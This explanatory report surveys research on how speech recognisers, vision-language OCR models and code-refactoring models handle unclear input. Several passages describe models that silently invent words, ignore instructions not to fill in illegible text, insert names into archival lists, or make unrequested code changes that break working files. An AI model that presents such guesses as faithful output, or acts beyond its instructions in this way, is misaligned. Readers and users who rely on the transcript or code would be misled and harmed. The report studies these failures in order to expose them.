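Speech recognisers can also invent text in the middle of real speech. The same group's HALAS dataset (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, *HALAS*, 2026) covers seven recognisers that ranked among the best in mid-2025, four of them versions of Whisper. Annotators listened to 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls and marked any text that didn't match sounds in the recording. The share of clips with invented or wrongly repeated text ranged from 21.4% for CrisperWhisper to 43.8% for an older version of Whisper.

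The researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed most, so these rates do not reflect everyday use. They also discarded recordings already tagged "inaudible", so HALAS provides little evidence about how recognisers handle unintelligible speech. Many of the inventions were harmless fillers such as "okay". But even for the models that produced mostly minor inventions, GPT-4o mini rated more than a quarter as seriously changing the meaning.

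Some recognisers rarely invent fluent text. Sayed, Singh and colleagues tested two smaller recognisers from Nvidia on about 10,000 recordings, many distorted, in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026). A simple check flagged 301 transcripts that differed sharply from what the speaker had said, and a language model judged only nine of these to be fluent inventions. The check missed some fluent inventions, but they still seem rare.

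Sayed and colleagues distinguish output that no longer reflects the audio from fluent invented text. A recogniser that stops following the audio may instead produce gibberish, repeat itself or write nothing. When the researchers disabled parts of the two models, none of the 354 outputs they classified was fluent invented text. Readers can at least see that something went wrong when the output is gibberish.

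### Signals inside the recogniser

Whisper's internal states contain information that its transcripts don't show. Glazer and colleagues trained simple classifiers on those states, using 400 recordings of speech and 400 of other sounds, and concentrated on sounds that Whisper had turned into coherent words. In layers 10 to 28 of the half of the model that writes text, the classifiers separated speech from non-speech with 100% accuracy. A transcription tool could use classifiers like these to warn that a line may not come from speech.

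The speech and the other sounds came from different collections, though, so the classifiers may have detected other differences between the collections. Telling a voice from a lawnmower is also much easier than telling a clear word from an unclear one. In a more relevant test, a classifier distinguished Whisper's perfect transcripts from its worst ones with 93.4% accuracy on audiobook recordings and 88.1% on a more varied collection. But that test left out the transcripts in between, which are mostly right with a doubtful word or two.

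Performance was much worse on natural speech. The best detector in the HALAS tests also used Whisper's internal states. It caught 58.5% of the transcripts with invented text, and only 53.9% of its warnings were correct. It also judged whole clips, so a warning could show a doctor that something in a recording might be wrong but not that the problem was the dose.

### Why checking may not repair a guess

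The usual safeguard is to have a person check the transcript against the recording, but reading a transcript changes what people hear, an effect known as priming. In the laboratory experiments of *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech*, distorted speech seemed clearer to listeners the more closely its sounds matched a text they had read, and even a partial match helped. Priming could therefore make a wrong word harder to catch when it sounds like the real one. More than two thirds of the substitutions that Harrington and colleagues found shared some or all of their sounds with the real words.

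Research on covert police recordings shows how strongly suggestion can affect what people hear. Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, played a minute of indistinct audio from a murder trial to 76 people and asked them to write down what they heard. One wrote "Adelaide bank account", a phrase Fraser had made up to fit the sounds loosely. Fraser then asked 37 of them to find that phrase in the recording. All 37 located it, and 25 said they definitely heard it. Thirty of the 37 then transcribed the audio again, and 24 included the full phrase.

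The other 39 listeners looked for "at the start we made a pact", an inaccurate police transcription that had helped to convict someone of murder. Nobody had written anything like it before it was suggested. Afterwards, seven of the 31 who transcribed again wrote it where the police had placed it. So the effect is weaker, but still present, when a phrase fits the sound badly.

Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, played 50 students four seconds of heavy breathing from a 1994 emergency call in New Zealand. A police officer had thought the caller said "I shot the prick", but experts for both sides at a retrial agreed that this was wrong. None of the students heard the phrase unprompted, but about half accepted it once the researchers suggested it. The number who heard no words at all fell from 19 to seven after one suggested phrase and to six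 after a second.

In an earlier experiment with the same call, many people who accepted the police version kept hearing it, according to The Conversation's *Covert recordings as evidence in court*. Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) concluded in *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* that a warning from the judge would probably not undo the effect.

Most recordings are much clearer than these. People who check automatic transcripts catch many errors, but they also miss important ones. Harrington's *Written evidence (POL0002)* to a House of Lords committee describes an experiment in which a speech recogniser turned "But yeah, no" into "Yeah I know". Only 40% of the people checking the transcript corrected it. Harrington and colleagues, all trained in phonetics or linguistics, also missed several errors in their own first rounds of checking.

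Using a language model to tidy the transcript can make checking even harder. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that if a recogniser writes "hypotension" instead of "hypertension", the language model will typically build the wrong word into a fluent sentence without flagging it. The paper doesn't test this, but the risk is another reason to look for doubtful words before any tidying.

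Showing the checker a blank in place of each doubtful word could reduce priming. The checker would listen, type what they heard, and only then see the recogniser's guess. None of these studies tested this with automatic transcripts, and it would work only if the software can tell which words are doubtful.

### Ways to keep doubt visible

The table shows five ways to write the doctor's mumbled dose.

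| Method | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the gap | Take [unintelligible] milligrams | Loses the fact that only two numbers fit |
| Bracket a guess | Take [fifty?] milligrams | Hides the other number and primes the listener |
| Give alternatives | Take [fifteen/fifty] milligrams | May leave out the right word |
| Show confidence | Take fifty (82%) milligrams | The percentage may reflect expectation more than sound |
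| Link to the audio | Take fifty [listen: 02:14] milligrams | Helps only if someone listens |

For the mumbled dose, writing both numbers the speaker might have said preserves the most information. Adding a timestamp takes almost no effort and works with any of the other methods.

Confidence scores are less helpful than they look. In the earlier example, the recogniser gives "fifty" a probability of 82% when the doctor mumbles and 90% when the door drowns the number out, even though the second recording contains no information about the number. A better warning would show how much the audio changed the word's probability, which is not at all in the case of the door. Developers could estimate this by comparing the probability with and without the audio.

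Alternative transcripts can also help software. *Auto Review* (2025) describes a system that extracts details from phone calls about benefits, where a recogniser might drop a digit from "10001234" or turn "Sabrina" into "Rina". Its error-correcting model is trained on several alternative transcripts of the calls, together with the correct details. This gives the model more to learn from than the recogniser's first choice alone.

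A list of alternative transcriptions can influence what someone hears when they listen to the recording. In Fraser and Kinoshita's experiment, 84% of the students who received "I can't breathe" as their first suggestion accepted it, compared with 68% of those who had already received a false phrase. The difference is only four people, with 25 students in each group, but it suggests that the order of alternatives might matter. It seems best to list alternatives for readers who have other evidence, and to leave unclear words blank for people whose job is to listen again.

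### What professional transcribers do

According to Harrington's evidence on criminal cases in England and Wales, experts have no national guidance on how to transcribe indistinct recordings. As far as Harrington knows, the police have none either. Experts can work for the courts without first proving that their methods are reliable.

Experts largely agree on good practice. They write several drafts, usually with at least two people, and include time points so others can find each passage. They also acknowledge when speech is unintelligible and write a report on the limits of the recording and the transcript.

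Independent transcribers typically begin without any information about the case. In one recording, the police thought the speakers were discussing the weight of drugs, but an independent transcript showed they were talking about how much they could lift in the gym. Someone who knew about the investigation could easily have heard it the way the police did.

Harrington recommends giving jurors good headphones and, ideally, a transcript linked to an audio player. But Harrington advises against giving them competing transcripts, because priming may favour whichever comes first, and thinks independent experts should settle disputes before the trial. An expert may need 60 to 100 minutes to transcribe one minute of indistinct audio.

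Instructions for handling unclear words depend on what the transcript is for. In *The Reliability and Validity of Speech-Language Pathologists’ Estimations of Intelligibility in Dysarthria*, researchers encouraged listeners transcribing people with a speech disorder to guess when unsure and to type "X" for words they couldn't understand. That makes sense in a listening test, but in a medical record, an unmarked guess would look the same as a word the transcriber heard clearly.

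### When a clean transcript is better

Few transcripts are used as evidence in a trial, and someone who wants the gist of a voice message or a searchable copy of a podcast has little use for brackets marking unclear speech. The recordings Harrington and colleagues used contained roughly one unintelligible passage per minute. At that rate, an hour-long podcast would have about 60 marks, many of them for words that no listener cares about. Harrington and colleagues also accept that leaving out hesitations and repetitions may be fine in a readable record, though not in a strictly word-for-word one.

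Subtitles leave especially little room for marks such as "[unclear]", since viewers have only a moment to read each line. But errors in subtitles also do harm. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed talks with either accurate or faulty subtitles to 207 people in the US. Those who saw faulty subtitles rated both the speaker and the content lower. The effect was similar for every accent, but recognisers make more mistakes with some accents, so speakers with those accents are likely to be harmed more. The study didn't test whether "[unclear]" would do less harm than a wrong word.

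A transcript can also show clean text while its file stores the doubtful words, their alternatives and their timestamps. A podcast listener would never need to see these details, but a journalist checking a quotation could display them. It still makes sense to mark a doubtful name, number or "not" in the clean text if someone is likely to act on it.

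## Transcribing damaged, misspelled or hard-to-read documents

A model that transcribes a document can make two kinds of error that look the same in the output. It can guess at letters or digits hidden by a stain or tear, as when a smudge covers the second digit of a house number and the model writes "48". It can also change clearly legible letters because they spell something unlikely, as when the first name on a form is clearly "Jhon" and the model writes "John".

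Strictly speaking, only the smudged digit can be ambiguous, and only if enough ink survives to narrow it to a few candidates. The letters of "Jhon" are clear, but it may be unclear whether the spelling is a mistake. Jhon is a common name in Colombia, so the spelling may be correct, and a bank comparing it with a passport needs it as written. Copying "Jhon" leaves both possibilities open, but if the model changes it to "John", readers of the transcript won't know that the original was spelled differently.

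### Guessing at letters that can't be read

Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) programs mainly match the shapes of letters. Vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, rely more on which words are likely, so they can fill in missing letters.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, built a test in which the right answer is sometimes to leave letters out. They blurred or covered characters in images of identity cards, receipts and invoices, then asked models for the affected information. A model should copy every character that a person could still recognise, including damaged ones, and leave a blank for the rest. In one example, the "e" in "Beautiful" is partly covered and the "ti" is completely covered, so the correct answer is "Beau" and "ful" with a blank between them.

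On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35, GPT-4o 30 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 27. He et al. then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with separate rewards for clear characters, damaged characters and the final answer. It scored 58 and remained about as good at reading ordinary documents as before. On damaged characters, the model scored 61 when trained with all three rewards and 44 when trained with only the reward for clear characters.

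These scores don't measure how often models guess. GPT-4o reads ordinary documents well but scored only 23 on the clear characters, so its low score probably partly reflects the answer format, which the trained model had been trained on. The commercial models in the test are also well out of date.

The rule suits some documents better than others. Any reader can supply the missing letters in "Beau ful", so leaving them out is over-flagging. But the surrounding digits in an identity number usually give no clue to a missing one, so leaving a blank is the only honest option. The rule also provides no way to record that a digit is either a 3 or an 8, which would help someone who has a second document to compare.

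Models also fill in unreadable text in real archival documents, even when told not to. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested 17 open systems on 175 microfilmed pages, mostly typewritten reports from the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973–1985. They told the systems that accepted free-form instructions not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. Yet most of the vision-language models whose output they show wrote plausible words for a region with no readable text. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from patterns the models had learned and not from the page.

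### Correcting letters that are clear

The most detailed evidence about overriding clear text comes from FaithC4, a test introduced by Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*. It has 1,455 single-page documents made from web text: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. The researchers altered about 5% of the characters on each page and rendered the result in clear type, so the correct transcription was never in doubt. They made three kinds of change, shown here on the word "standard":

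- Scrambling the inner letters: "sdanartd" (in English and Korean only)
- Swapping in similar-looking letters: "stsndord"
- Replacing every letter at random: "xkpmewqi"

The researchers gave the pages to 15 systems: eight general vision-language models, five models specialised for documents, and two traditional OCR programs. They prompted the general models for all the text without mentioning odd spellings.

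When a system got a scrambled English word wrong, Lee and colleagues checked whether it had written the original, unscrambled word. The share of errors that restored the original word ranged from 0% for Gemini 3 Flash and both traditional programs to 58.63% for olmOCR-2-7B. These must be shares of the errors, not of all scrambled words as the paper says, because the categories add up to 100% without including correct transcriptions. olmOCR got 4.81% of the scrambled words wrong, so it restored about 2.8% of all scrambled words. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for other systems.

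| System | Type | Scrambled words it got wrong | Share of those errors that restored the original | Share of all scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| docTR | Traditional | 0.80% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Specialised | 1.15% | 16.16% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% |
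| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 3.95% | 31.33% | 1.2% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Specialised | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% |

So even the systems that rewrote the most copied the great majority of scrambled words correctly. An English page had about 44 scrambled words, and olmOCR would restore roughly one of them. That is a small problem in a newsletter but could be a serious one in a list of names.

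The altered words also led to mistakes elsewhere on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on the original English pages, but 2.93% of the *unaltered* words wrong on the scrambled pages. Since unaltered words make up about 93% of a page, they account for roughly nine in ten of the model's errors on the scrambled pages. Tesseract's error rate on unaltered words rose only from 0.40% to 0.57%. Someone using a vision-language model on a badly misspelled page should therefore check the correctly spelled words too.

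Lee and colleagues report that in all three languages, traditional programs lost the least accuracy and general models lost the most. However, Qwen3-VL-4B did slightly better on the altered Chinese pages than on the originals. Traditional software isn't always an alternative, because Tesseract's word error rate was 40% even on unaltered Korean pages.

Some text looks like a mistake but is correct, such as the Amazon product code B0CNSR37BD. Lee and colleagues asked models to find such codes in 150 real documents. Five general models that read the page images directly scored between 35% and 94%. When an OCR system transcribed the pages first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for the codes in the text, scores ranged from 74% to 99%. Separating reading from interpretation may have helped, but the higher scores may also reflect that Claude is a much stronger model than the other five.

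The researchers examined the 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-4B to see where the rewriting happens. They highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages, asked the model to read it, and compared the model's internal activity for the original and altered versions of the word. The activity was almost identical up to layer 12, began to differ by layer 16, and differed most in the last layer. There, the average similarity to the original (where 1 means the same pattern) was 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for similar-looking letters and 0.32 for random letters.

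The model restored the original word in 4.9% of scrambled cases and 6.0% of cases with similar-looking letters, but never when the letters were random. Of the 20 scrambled words it restored, 19 were in the quarter of cases where the activity had moved least from the original, and it restored nearly a fifth of the words in that quarter. It restored 8–10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none that were longer.

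Lee and colleagues conclude that the model replaces an altered word with the original when its internal representations of the two stay close. This may be partly circular, because activity in the last layer largely determines what the model writes next. A model that is about to write "problem" will therefore have activity similar to when it has just read "problem". They also found that the model gave altered words more attention, meaning more weight in its calculations. This is only weak evidence for their inference that the model detects the change but fails to act on it.

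Telling a model not to correct anything only partly helps. Lee and colleagues gave two small Qwen models a prompt that warned of typos and asked for everything exactly as it appeared. The extra errors caused by the altered words fell by roughly 30–50%, but errors on unaltered pages rose. Qwen3-VL-4B's errors per 100 words rose from 0.29 to 0.66 on unaltered pages and fell from 2.33 to 1.73 on scrambled pages. By these figures, the instruction reduces that model's total errors only if more than about 38% of the pages are as badly scrambled as the test pages. For Qwen3.5-4B, the threshold is about 20%. Someone transcribing a contract might still accept a few more errors overall in return for fewer silent corrections.

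In the Uruguayan study, the models that accepted instructions were also told to preserve spelling, but they did so inconsistently. With reasoning turned on, Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas", a misspelling of *abejas* ("bees"), but kept "permamentes", a misspelling of *permanentes* ("permanent"). Inconsistent correction may be worse for a historian than correcting everything, because then neither a normal spelling nor an odd one is good evidence of what the typist wrote.

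Gardella and colleagues also found that models swapped one person or country for another, usually where the page was clearly legible, and added names to lists. Researchers use archives like this one to identify victims of state violence, so an invented name could do harm. The study describes examples of these errors but doesn't count them, so it can't show how common they are.

Training a model on literal transcriptions doesn't completely prevent modernisation either. Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026), in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with TrOCR, a smaller model built for reading text. They trained both on about 195,000 images of single lines, with transcriptions that kept the original spelling, and tested them on about 10,000 lines from historical English books. Qwen got 0.60% of characters wrong and TrOCR 1.05%.

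However, Qwen's mistakes were often harder to spot, which is one reason a low error rate alone can be misleading. It changed "Antient history" to "Ancient history", "imploy" to "employ", and "rigorously enforced" to "merely enforced". TrOCR turned "see Lords" into "see hards", which a proofreader would probably question. Both models made many errors that were real words, and they normalised spelling at similar overall rates once the researchers allowed for the old long *s*. The evidence that Qwen modernises more therefore comes mostly from examples. Vesalainen and colleagues think Qwen's lower error rate may still make it the better choice, even for careful editorial work, as long as editors know what to look for.

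### How editors record doubt

Editors of ancient texts had to solve this problem long before computers. In 1931, scholars agreed on a shared set of signs, now known as the Leiden system. Fournet, Ast and colleagues, in *Guidelines for editing papyri*, set out how papyrologists should use it today. The main signs are:

| Sign | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ạḅ | Damaged letters that the editor can identify only from context |
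| ... | Traces of three letters that nobody can read |
| [...] | Three letters lost in a hole or tear |
| [abc] | Lost letters that the editor has restored |
| ⟨abc⟩ | Letters that the writer left out by mistake |
| a(bc) | An abbreviation that the editor has written out |

The dot under a letter lets an editor use context without hiding the doubt. In the guidelines' fictional tax receipt, the first four letters of a taxpayer's name are hard to read. Other documents mention a Cornelius with the same father, so the editor writes "Cornelius" and puts dots under those four letters. A later editor with a better photograph can see which letters to check. A vision-language model that wrote "Cornelius" without the dots would probably be using similar reasoning, but readers couldn't tell that it had relied on context.

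The guidelines also separate doubt about what is on the page from doubt about what it means. If an editor has trouble reading a symbol, a question mark goes inside the bracket that explains it. If the symbol is clear but its meaning isn't, the question mark goes outside. Editors keep the writer's misspellings in the main text and put the standard forms in the notes below. They also keep words that the writer repeated by accident, marking them with curly brackets.

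A dot shows that a letter is doubtful but doesn't list the alternatives. The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), a widely used standard for marking up texts, can record both the doubt and the alternatives. Its guidelines recommend the tag `damage` for damaged text that the editor can still read with confidence, `unclear` for partly illegible text, and `gap` for illegible text. Editors can also add a reason or a level of confidence. UNF DHI's *Doubts, Comments and Editorial Additions*, for example, marks the signature "J. Henderson" as low certainty because the handwriting is difficult.

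An editor records alternative readings by putting several `unclear` tags inside a `choice` tag. EpiDoc's *Ambiguous Characters with Alternatives Offered* (2025), part of a guide to using TEI for ancient documents, has an example from an inscription in which the remains of one letter fit seven Greek capitals, and the file lists all seven.

Here is an invented line from an old account book, transcribed three ways. The first letter of the surname is damaged and could be B or P, and a hole has removed the second digit of the number of bags.

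| Version | Transcription |
|---|---|
| Literal, with Leiden signs | Pd Jhon Ḅarker for 1[.] baggs of wheate |
| Literal, with TEI tags | `Pd Jhon <choice><unclear>B</unclear><unclear>P</unclear></choice>arker for 1<gap reason="lost" quantity="1" unit="character"/> baggs of wheate` |
| Normalised | Paid John Barker (or Parker) for 10–19 bags of wheat |

The Leiden version is compact but omits Parker. The TEI version includes both surnames, but most people would need software to read it comfortably. The normalised version is the easiest to read and keeps the doubt about the surname and the number, but it loses the spelling "Jhon". Like the marks for unclear speech, these signs help only if the transcriber puts them in the right places, and the "[ilegible]" result suggests that prompting alone doesn't yet make models do this reliably.

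### When a normalised text is better

Many readers have no use for original spellings such as "baggs of wheate". Someone turning a grandmother's recipe cards into a cookbook wants standard spelling, and someone searching an archive for "employ" wants to find "imploy" as well. Software that analyses grammar or finds names also tends to work worse on unmodernised text. For these uses, silently correcting a plain error does little harm.

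Producing only the normalised text is still risky because it combines two jobs, reading the letters and expanding the abbreviations. Clérice, Bawden and colleagues (2026) show one Latin line at three levels in *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin*. The most literal version keeps the shape of every letter and sign, as in "usib3" and "calo2". The middle version standardises the letter shapes but keeps the abbreviations, giving "usib;" and "calor". The normalised version has "usibus" and "calor". If a system writes only the normalised version and gets a word wrong, the reader can't tell which job caused the error.

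Such mistakes can change the meaning completely. Clérice and colleagues cite a system that expanded "dia" to the Latin for "deacon" instead of "devil". Names are especially difficult. In a medical text, "G. dixit" almost certainly means "Galen said", so a normaliser can write out the name. But in a charter, the "S." in "S. Parisiensis" could be Stephanus, Severinus or someone else, so Clérice and colleagues recommend leaving it abbreviated.

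Training data can teach models to resolve ambiguity without marking it. Torres Aguilar (2025), in *TRIDIS*, describes a collection of almost 200,000 manuscript lines whose transcriptions usually expand abbreviations silently and modernise punctuation. Torres Aguilar notes that the "T." in one name could stand for Thomas, Teobald or Theodulf. A model trained on silent expansions learns from many examples of expanded abbreviations but few that mark the added letters as an editor's interpretation.

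Clérice and colleagues propose transcribing the manuscript literally first, then normalising it separately. Their normalising model got 6.7% of characters wrong, so the literal version is needed for checking. The model also gives only one output, which is a problem when an Old French text uses both "molt" and "moult" and then abbreviates the word to "mlt", which could stand for either spelling. They suggest that future versions should represent several possible outputs.

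For everyday work, a model could give the literal text and the normalised text in parallel columns and list any changes to names, numbers or meaning. It should write the literal column first, from the image, because nobody can reliably recover the original spellings from a modernised text. A traditional OCR program can help check transcriptions of clean print. On the Uruguayan microfilm, though, docTR got about a quarter of the words wrong on a typical page, so comparing its output with a vision-language model's would flag far too many words.

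One file can also hold both versions. If a stonecutter carved "syb" and the editor reads it as "sub", the editor can use EpiDoc to record the original letter and the correction together inside a `choice` tag. One display setting marks the corrected letter, and another shows a plain "sub". TEI files can also link any part of a transcription to the matching area of the page image, as TEI's *Representation of Primary Sources* explains. A reader who doubts "Barker" could then click the name to see the damaged letter.

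## Refactoring code whose intent is unclear

Refactoring is usually defined as "improving the internal structure of software without altering its external behavior", a phrase *RefactorPlatform* (2026) quotes from a 1999 book by Martin Fowler and co-authors. By this definition, splitting a long function in two is refactoring, but changing the day on which a customer owes a fee is not, even if the new day is correct.

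External behaviour is whatever a program's callers (the people and other code that use it) can observe. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts return values, errors, printed output and exit codes as external behaviour.

When old code does something odd, the file often doesn't show whether the behaviour is a bug or something callers rely on. Unlike an ambiguous programming requirement, existing code already defines the behaviour, so only the intention is in doubt. A model refactoring the code doesn't have to guess that intention, since it can keep the odd behaviour, report it, and leave the decision to someone who knows more.

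### A late fee at 30 days

Suppose a user asks a model to tidy this function:

```python
# Charge the late fee at 30 days or more.
def late_fee(days):
    if days > 30:
        fee = 5
    else:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

The comment and the code conflict on day 30. The programmer may have typed `>` instead of `>=`, or the company may have later given customers an extra day, and someone updated the condition but forgot the comment. The version history or the customers' contract might show which is right, but a model with only this file can't resolve the conflict.

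A silent fix looks like this:

```python
# Charge the late fee at 30 days or more.
def late_fee(days):
    return 5 if days >= 30 else 0
```

The code is shorter and now matches its comment, so a reviewer may see nothing wrong. But a customer who pays on day 30 owes 5 more than before.

The alternative makes the same structural change, keeps the condition and records the conflict:

```python
# Original comment: "Charge the late fee at 30 days or more."
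# UNRESOLVED: the code charges only after day 30. Behaviour kept.
def late_fee(days):
    return 5 if days > 30 else 0
```

The model should also mention the conflict in its reply, since the user may not read the comments.

| Days late | Original fee | After the silent fix | With behaviour kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Tests at 10 and 45 days pass for both versions. Only the test `late_fee(30) == 0` tells them apart.

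Behavioural tests would not catch a model that rewrote a comment to match the code, as in the earlier age-discount example, so someone also has to compare the comments before and after the refactoring.

### When comments and code disagree

The closest evidence on cases like this comes from *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026), which used 45 short Python functions, each written in three versions. In one version, the code matched the function's name and comment. In the other two, a small edit to either the wording or the code made them conflict, for example by replacing "even" with "odd".

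Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then predicted what each function would output. They were right 73–89% of the time when the code and wording agreed, but only 33–64% when the two conflicted. Many of the wrong answers matched what the comment or name implied.

The models also wrote three tests for each function. For the conflicting versions, 18–42% of the tests expected the result that the wording implied. Up to 15% used inputs for which both readings give the same result, such as 45 days in a late-fee test, so they pass without revealing the conflict.

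These figures probably overstate the problem, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only conflicts that affected at least one of the models. The models are also small and old, and none of them was refactoring. A test that follows the comment is still useful if the comment is right, because it will expose the bug. But a test meant to record what the code does now needs expected values that come from running the code.

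### How often refactoring changes behaviour

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (February 2026), Dristi and Dwyer asked six models to simplify or speed up 364 Python programs, all reference solutions from three sets of programming exercises. The models were GPT-4o and five open models: CodeLlama, Codestral, StarChat2, Qwen-2.5-Coder and Olmo-3.

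They checked the results with *differential fuzzing*, which compares two programs on a large number of automatically generated inputs:

1. Work out which inputs are valid, such as a list of whole numbers and a position within that list. GPT-4 had drafted these rules for an earlier study, and people had checked them.
2. Have a program called a fuzzer generate inputs that follow the rules. There were 2,000 for each single function and 1,000 for each longer program.
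3. Run the original and the refactored version on every input.
4. Compare the outputs. One difference is enough to count the refactoring as not equivalent.

A difference proves that the behaviour changed, but doesn't show which version is right. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the fuzzer tries only some of the possible inputs. Suppose it tests the late fee with 2,000 whole numbers chosen at random. It has a 99.6% chance of trying day 30 if the numbers lie between 0 and 365, but only about a 0.2% chance if they lie between 0 and a million. Fuzzers can use better methods of choosing inputs, but anyone who has read the comment can test day 30 directly.

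The six models produced 4,368 refactorings. Dristi and Dwyer discarded those that timed out or failed to compile and analysed the other 3,538. The share that changed behaviour ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. It was higher for longer programs (32%) than for single functions (22–25%), and about the same for refactorings meant to simplify code as for those meant to speed it up.

The exercises' own tests missed 202 of the 933 non-equivalent refactorings (21.65%). Having more tests didn't help much. The longer programs had about 21 tests each and one set of functions had only three, yet the tests missed about 22% of the non-equivalent refactorings in both.

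The prompts allowed only code, with no explanations or comments, so a model that noticed a conflict had no way to report it. Following this instruction literally would also mean deleting comments like the one about 30 days. A model that couldn't make a safe change could return the program unchanged, which always passes the equivalence check but leaves the code unrefactored.

### The no-change baseline

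A refactored file should work at least as well as the original. Mahmud, Khondaker and colleagues tested this on 100 files from a 2014 version of WordPress, the website software (*When Modernization Breaks Working Code*, October 2026). Five models had to update each file to PHP 8.3, a much newer version of its programming language, while preserving its behaviour. The models saw one file at a time and couldn't run any code.

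The researchers wrote 630 hidden checks and ran them on the untouched files as well, for a no-change baseline. They also tested Rector, which updates PHP code using fixed rules.

| Version | Files that pass every check | Working files broken | Failing files fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| Rector | 82 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59 | 32 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 58 | 33 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 38 | 10 |
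| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 40 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 51 | 1 |

Every model left fewer working files than it started with, and most of the damage was unnecessary. Rector's rules found 511 outdated constructs in the files, but only 37 of them fail or behave differently in PHP 8.3. Of the 73 working files with none of those 37 constructs, each model broke between 26 and 44, and Rector broke six.

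The prompt may have contributed, because asking for "PHP 8.3 standards" invites optional changes. Mahmud and colleagues also chose files with many outdated constructs and collected one answer per file. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the counts are weak evidence about current models. The baseline is still worth copying, because without it Claude's 59 working files could look like progress.

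Rule-based tools make mistakes too. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) collects 226 known refactoring bugs from three popular programming tools. In one, a program reads the first item of a list only if a condition holds. The tool moves this code into a new function and passes the item to it, so the program now reads the item every time and crashes if the list is empty.

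### Code that the model can't see

Some of the WordPress failures depended on code in other files. One method originally returned an error object for unsupported options, and its callers expect that object. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the method throw an exception instead, a more modern way to report errors. Nothing in the file showed that this would break the callers.

Another common question was whether a value could be null, meaning that it holds nothing. Take `trim($title)`, which removes spaces from the ends of a title. If `$title` is null, PHP 8.3 treats it as empty text but issues a warning that this use is outdated. Whether it is ever null often depends on what other files pass in. A model has at least three options:

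- Leave the line alone, which keeps the behaviour and the possible warning.
- Write `trim($title ?? '')`, which replaces null with empty text and works either way.
- Declare that the function accepts only text, which makes the program crash if a caller passes null.

The third option silently resolves the ambiguity. Mahmud and colleagues found files that failed because newly declared types rejected values the original had accepted. The second option would have been safe here, but the models rarely made changes of this kind. They updated only 8–33% of the 85 constructs that still run but cause warnings, 81 of which fell under a single rule about possibly null text.

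A method that nothing else in its file uses is also ambiguous, because it may be dead code or other programs may call it. *REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on refactoring Java files. When prompted directly, with instructions to preserve public methods (those that other code can call), the models removed at least one in 112 of 450 outputs. A workflow with planning and automatic checks reduced this to 46. The study didn't run the programs, so some of the removals may have been harmless.

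The same researchers looked for actual damage to callers in *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026). They found at least one broken caller for 106 of 1,455 refactored Java files (7.3%), even though the models had information about how each file connects to the rest of its project. Their screening also rated 93.8% of the files high-risk, which seems far too cautious. Targeted tests gave conclusive results for only 65 files, and 60 of those passed, including 50 rated high-risk.

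### Which failures resolve an ambiguity

Neither Dristi and Dwyer nor Mahmud and colleagues separate ambiguities that a model silently resolved from ordinary mistakes, so their failure rates don't show how often models resolve ambiguity in code.

Claude Sonnet 4 gave a special PHP method a return type that the language forbids, so the file failed to load. This is an ordinary mistake, because it fits no reading of the original code. Declaring that a title is never null fits one reading, so it silently resolves an ambiguity. Replacing the error object with an exception is harder to classify. The model may have assumed that no caller needed the object, or it may not have considered callers at all. Either way, it had been instructed to preserve outputs, so it should have kept the error object.

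Most of the failures in the Python study are probably ordinary mistakes, because solutions to programming exercises usually have a clear purpose. In the WordPress study, PHP could not load 29–51% of each model's files with new failures, and most of these also look like ordinary mistakes. The rest could be ordinary mistakes or wrong guesses about the code's intent.

The difference affects the remedy. A compiler or a test run catches many ordinary mistakes, but neither can show which day the company intended.

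### Agents that can run code

Newer systems can run a program, read the errors and try again. Wang and colleagues tested six of them in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The 60 tasks ranged from short routines to whole projects, and the goal was to make the code faster without changing its behaviour. Each system attempted every task three times.

Depending on the system, 57–80% of attempts passed every hidden check of behaviour. When the agents edited code in its original language, the average pass rate was 86.5%. Rewriting it in another language was harder, and the rate fell to 32.6% for medium-sized packages. These tasks are much larger than the Python exercises, so the pass rates are not directly comparable.

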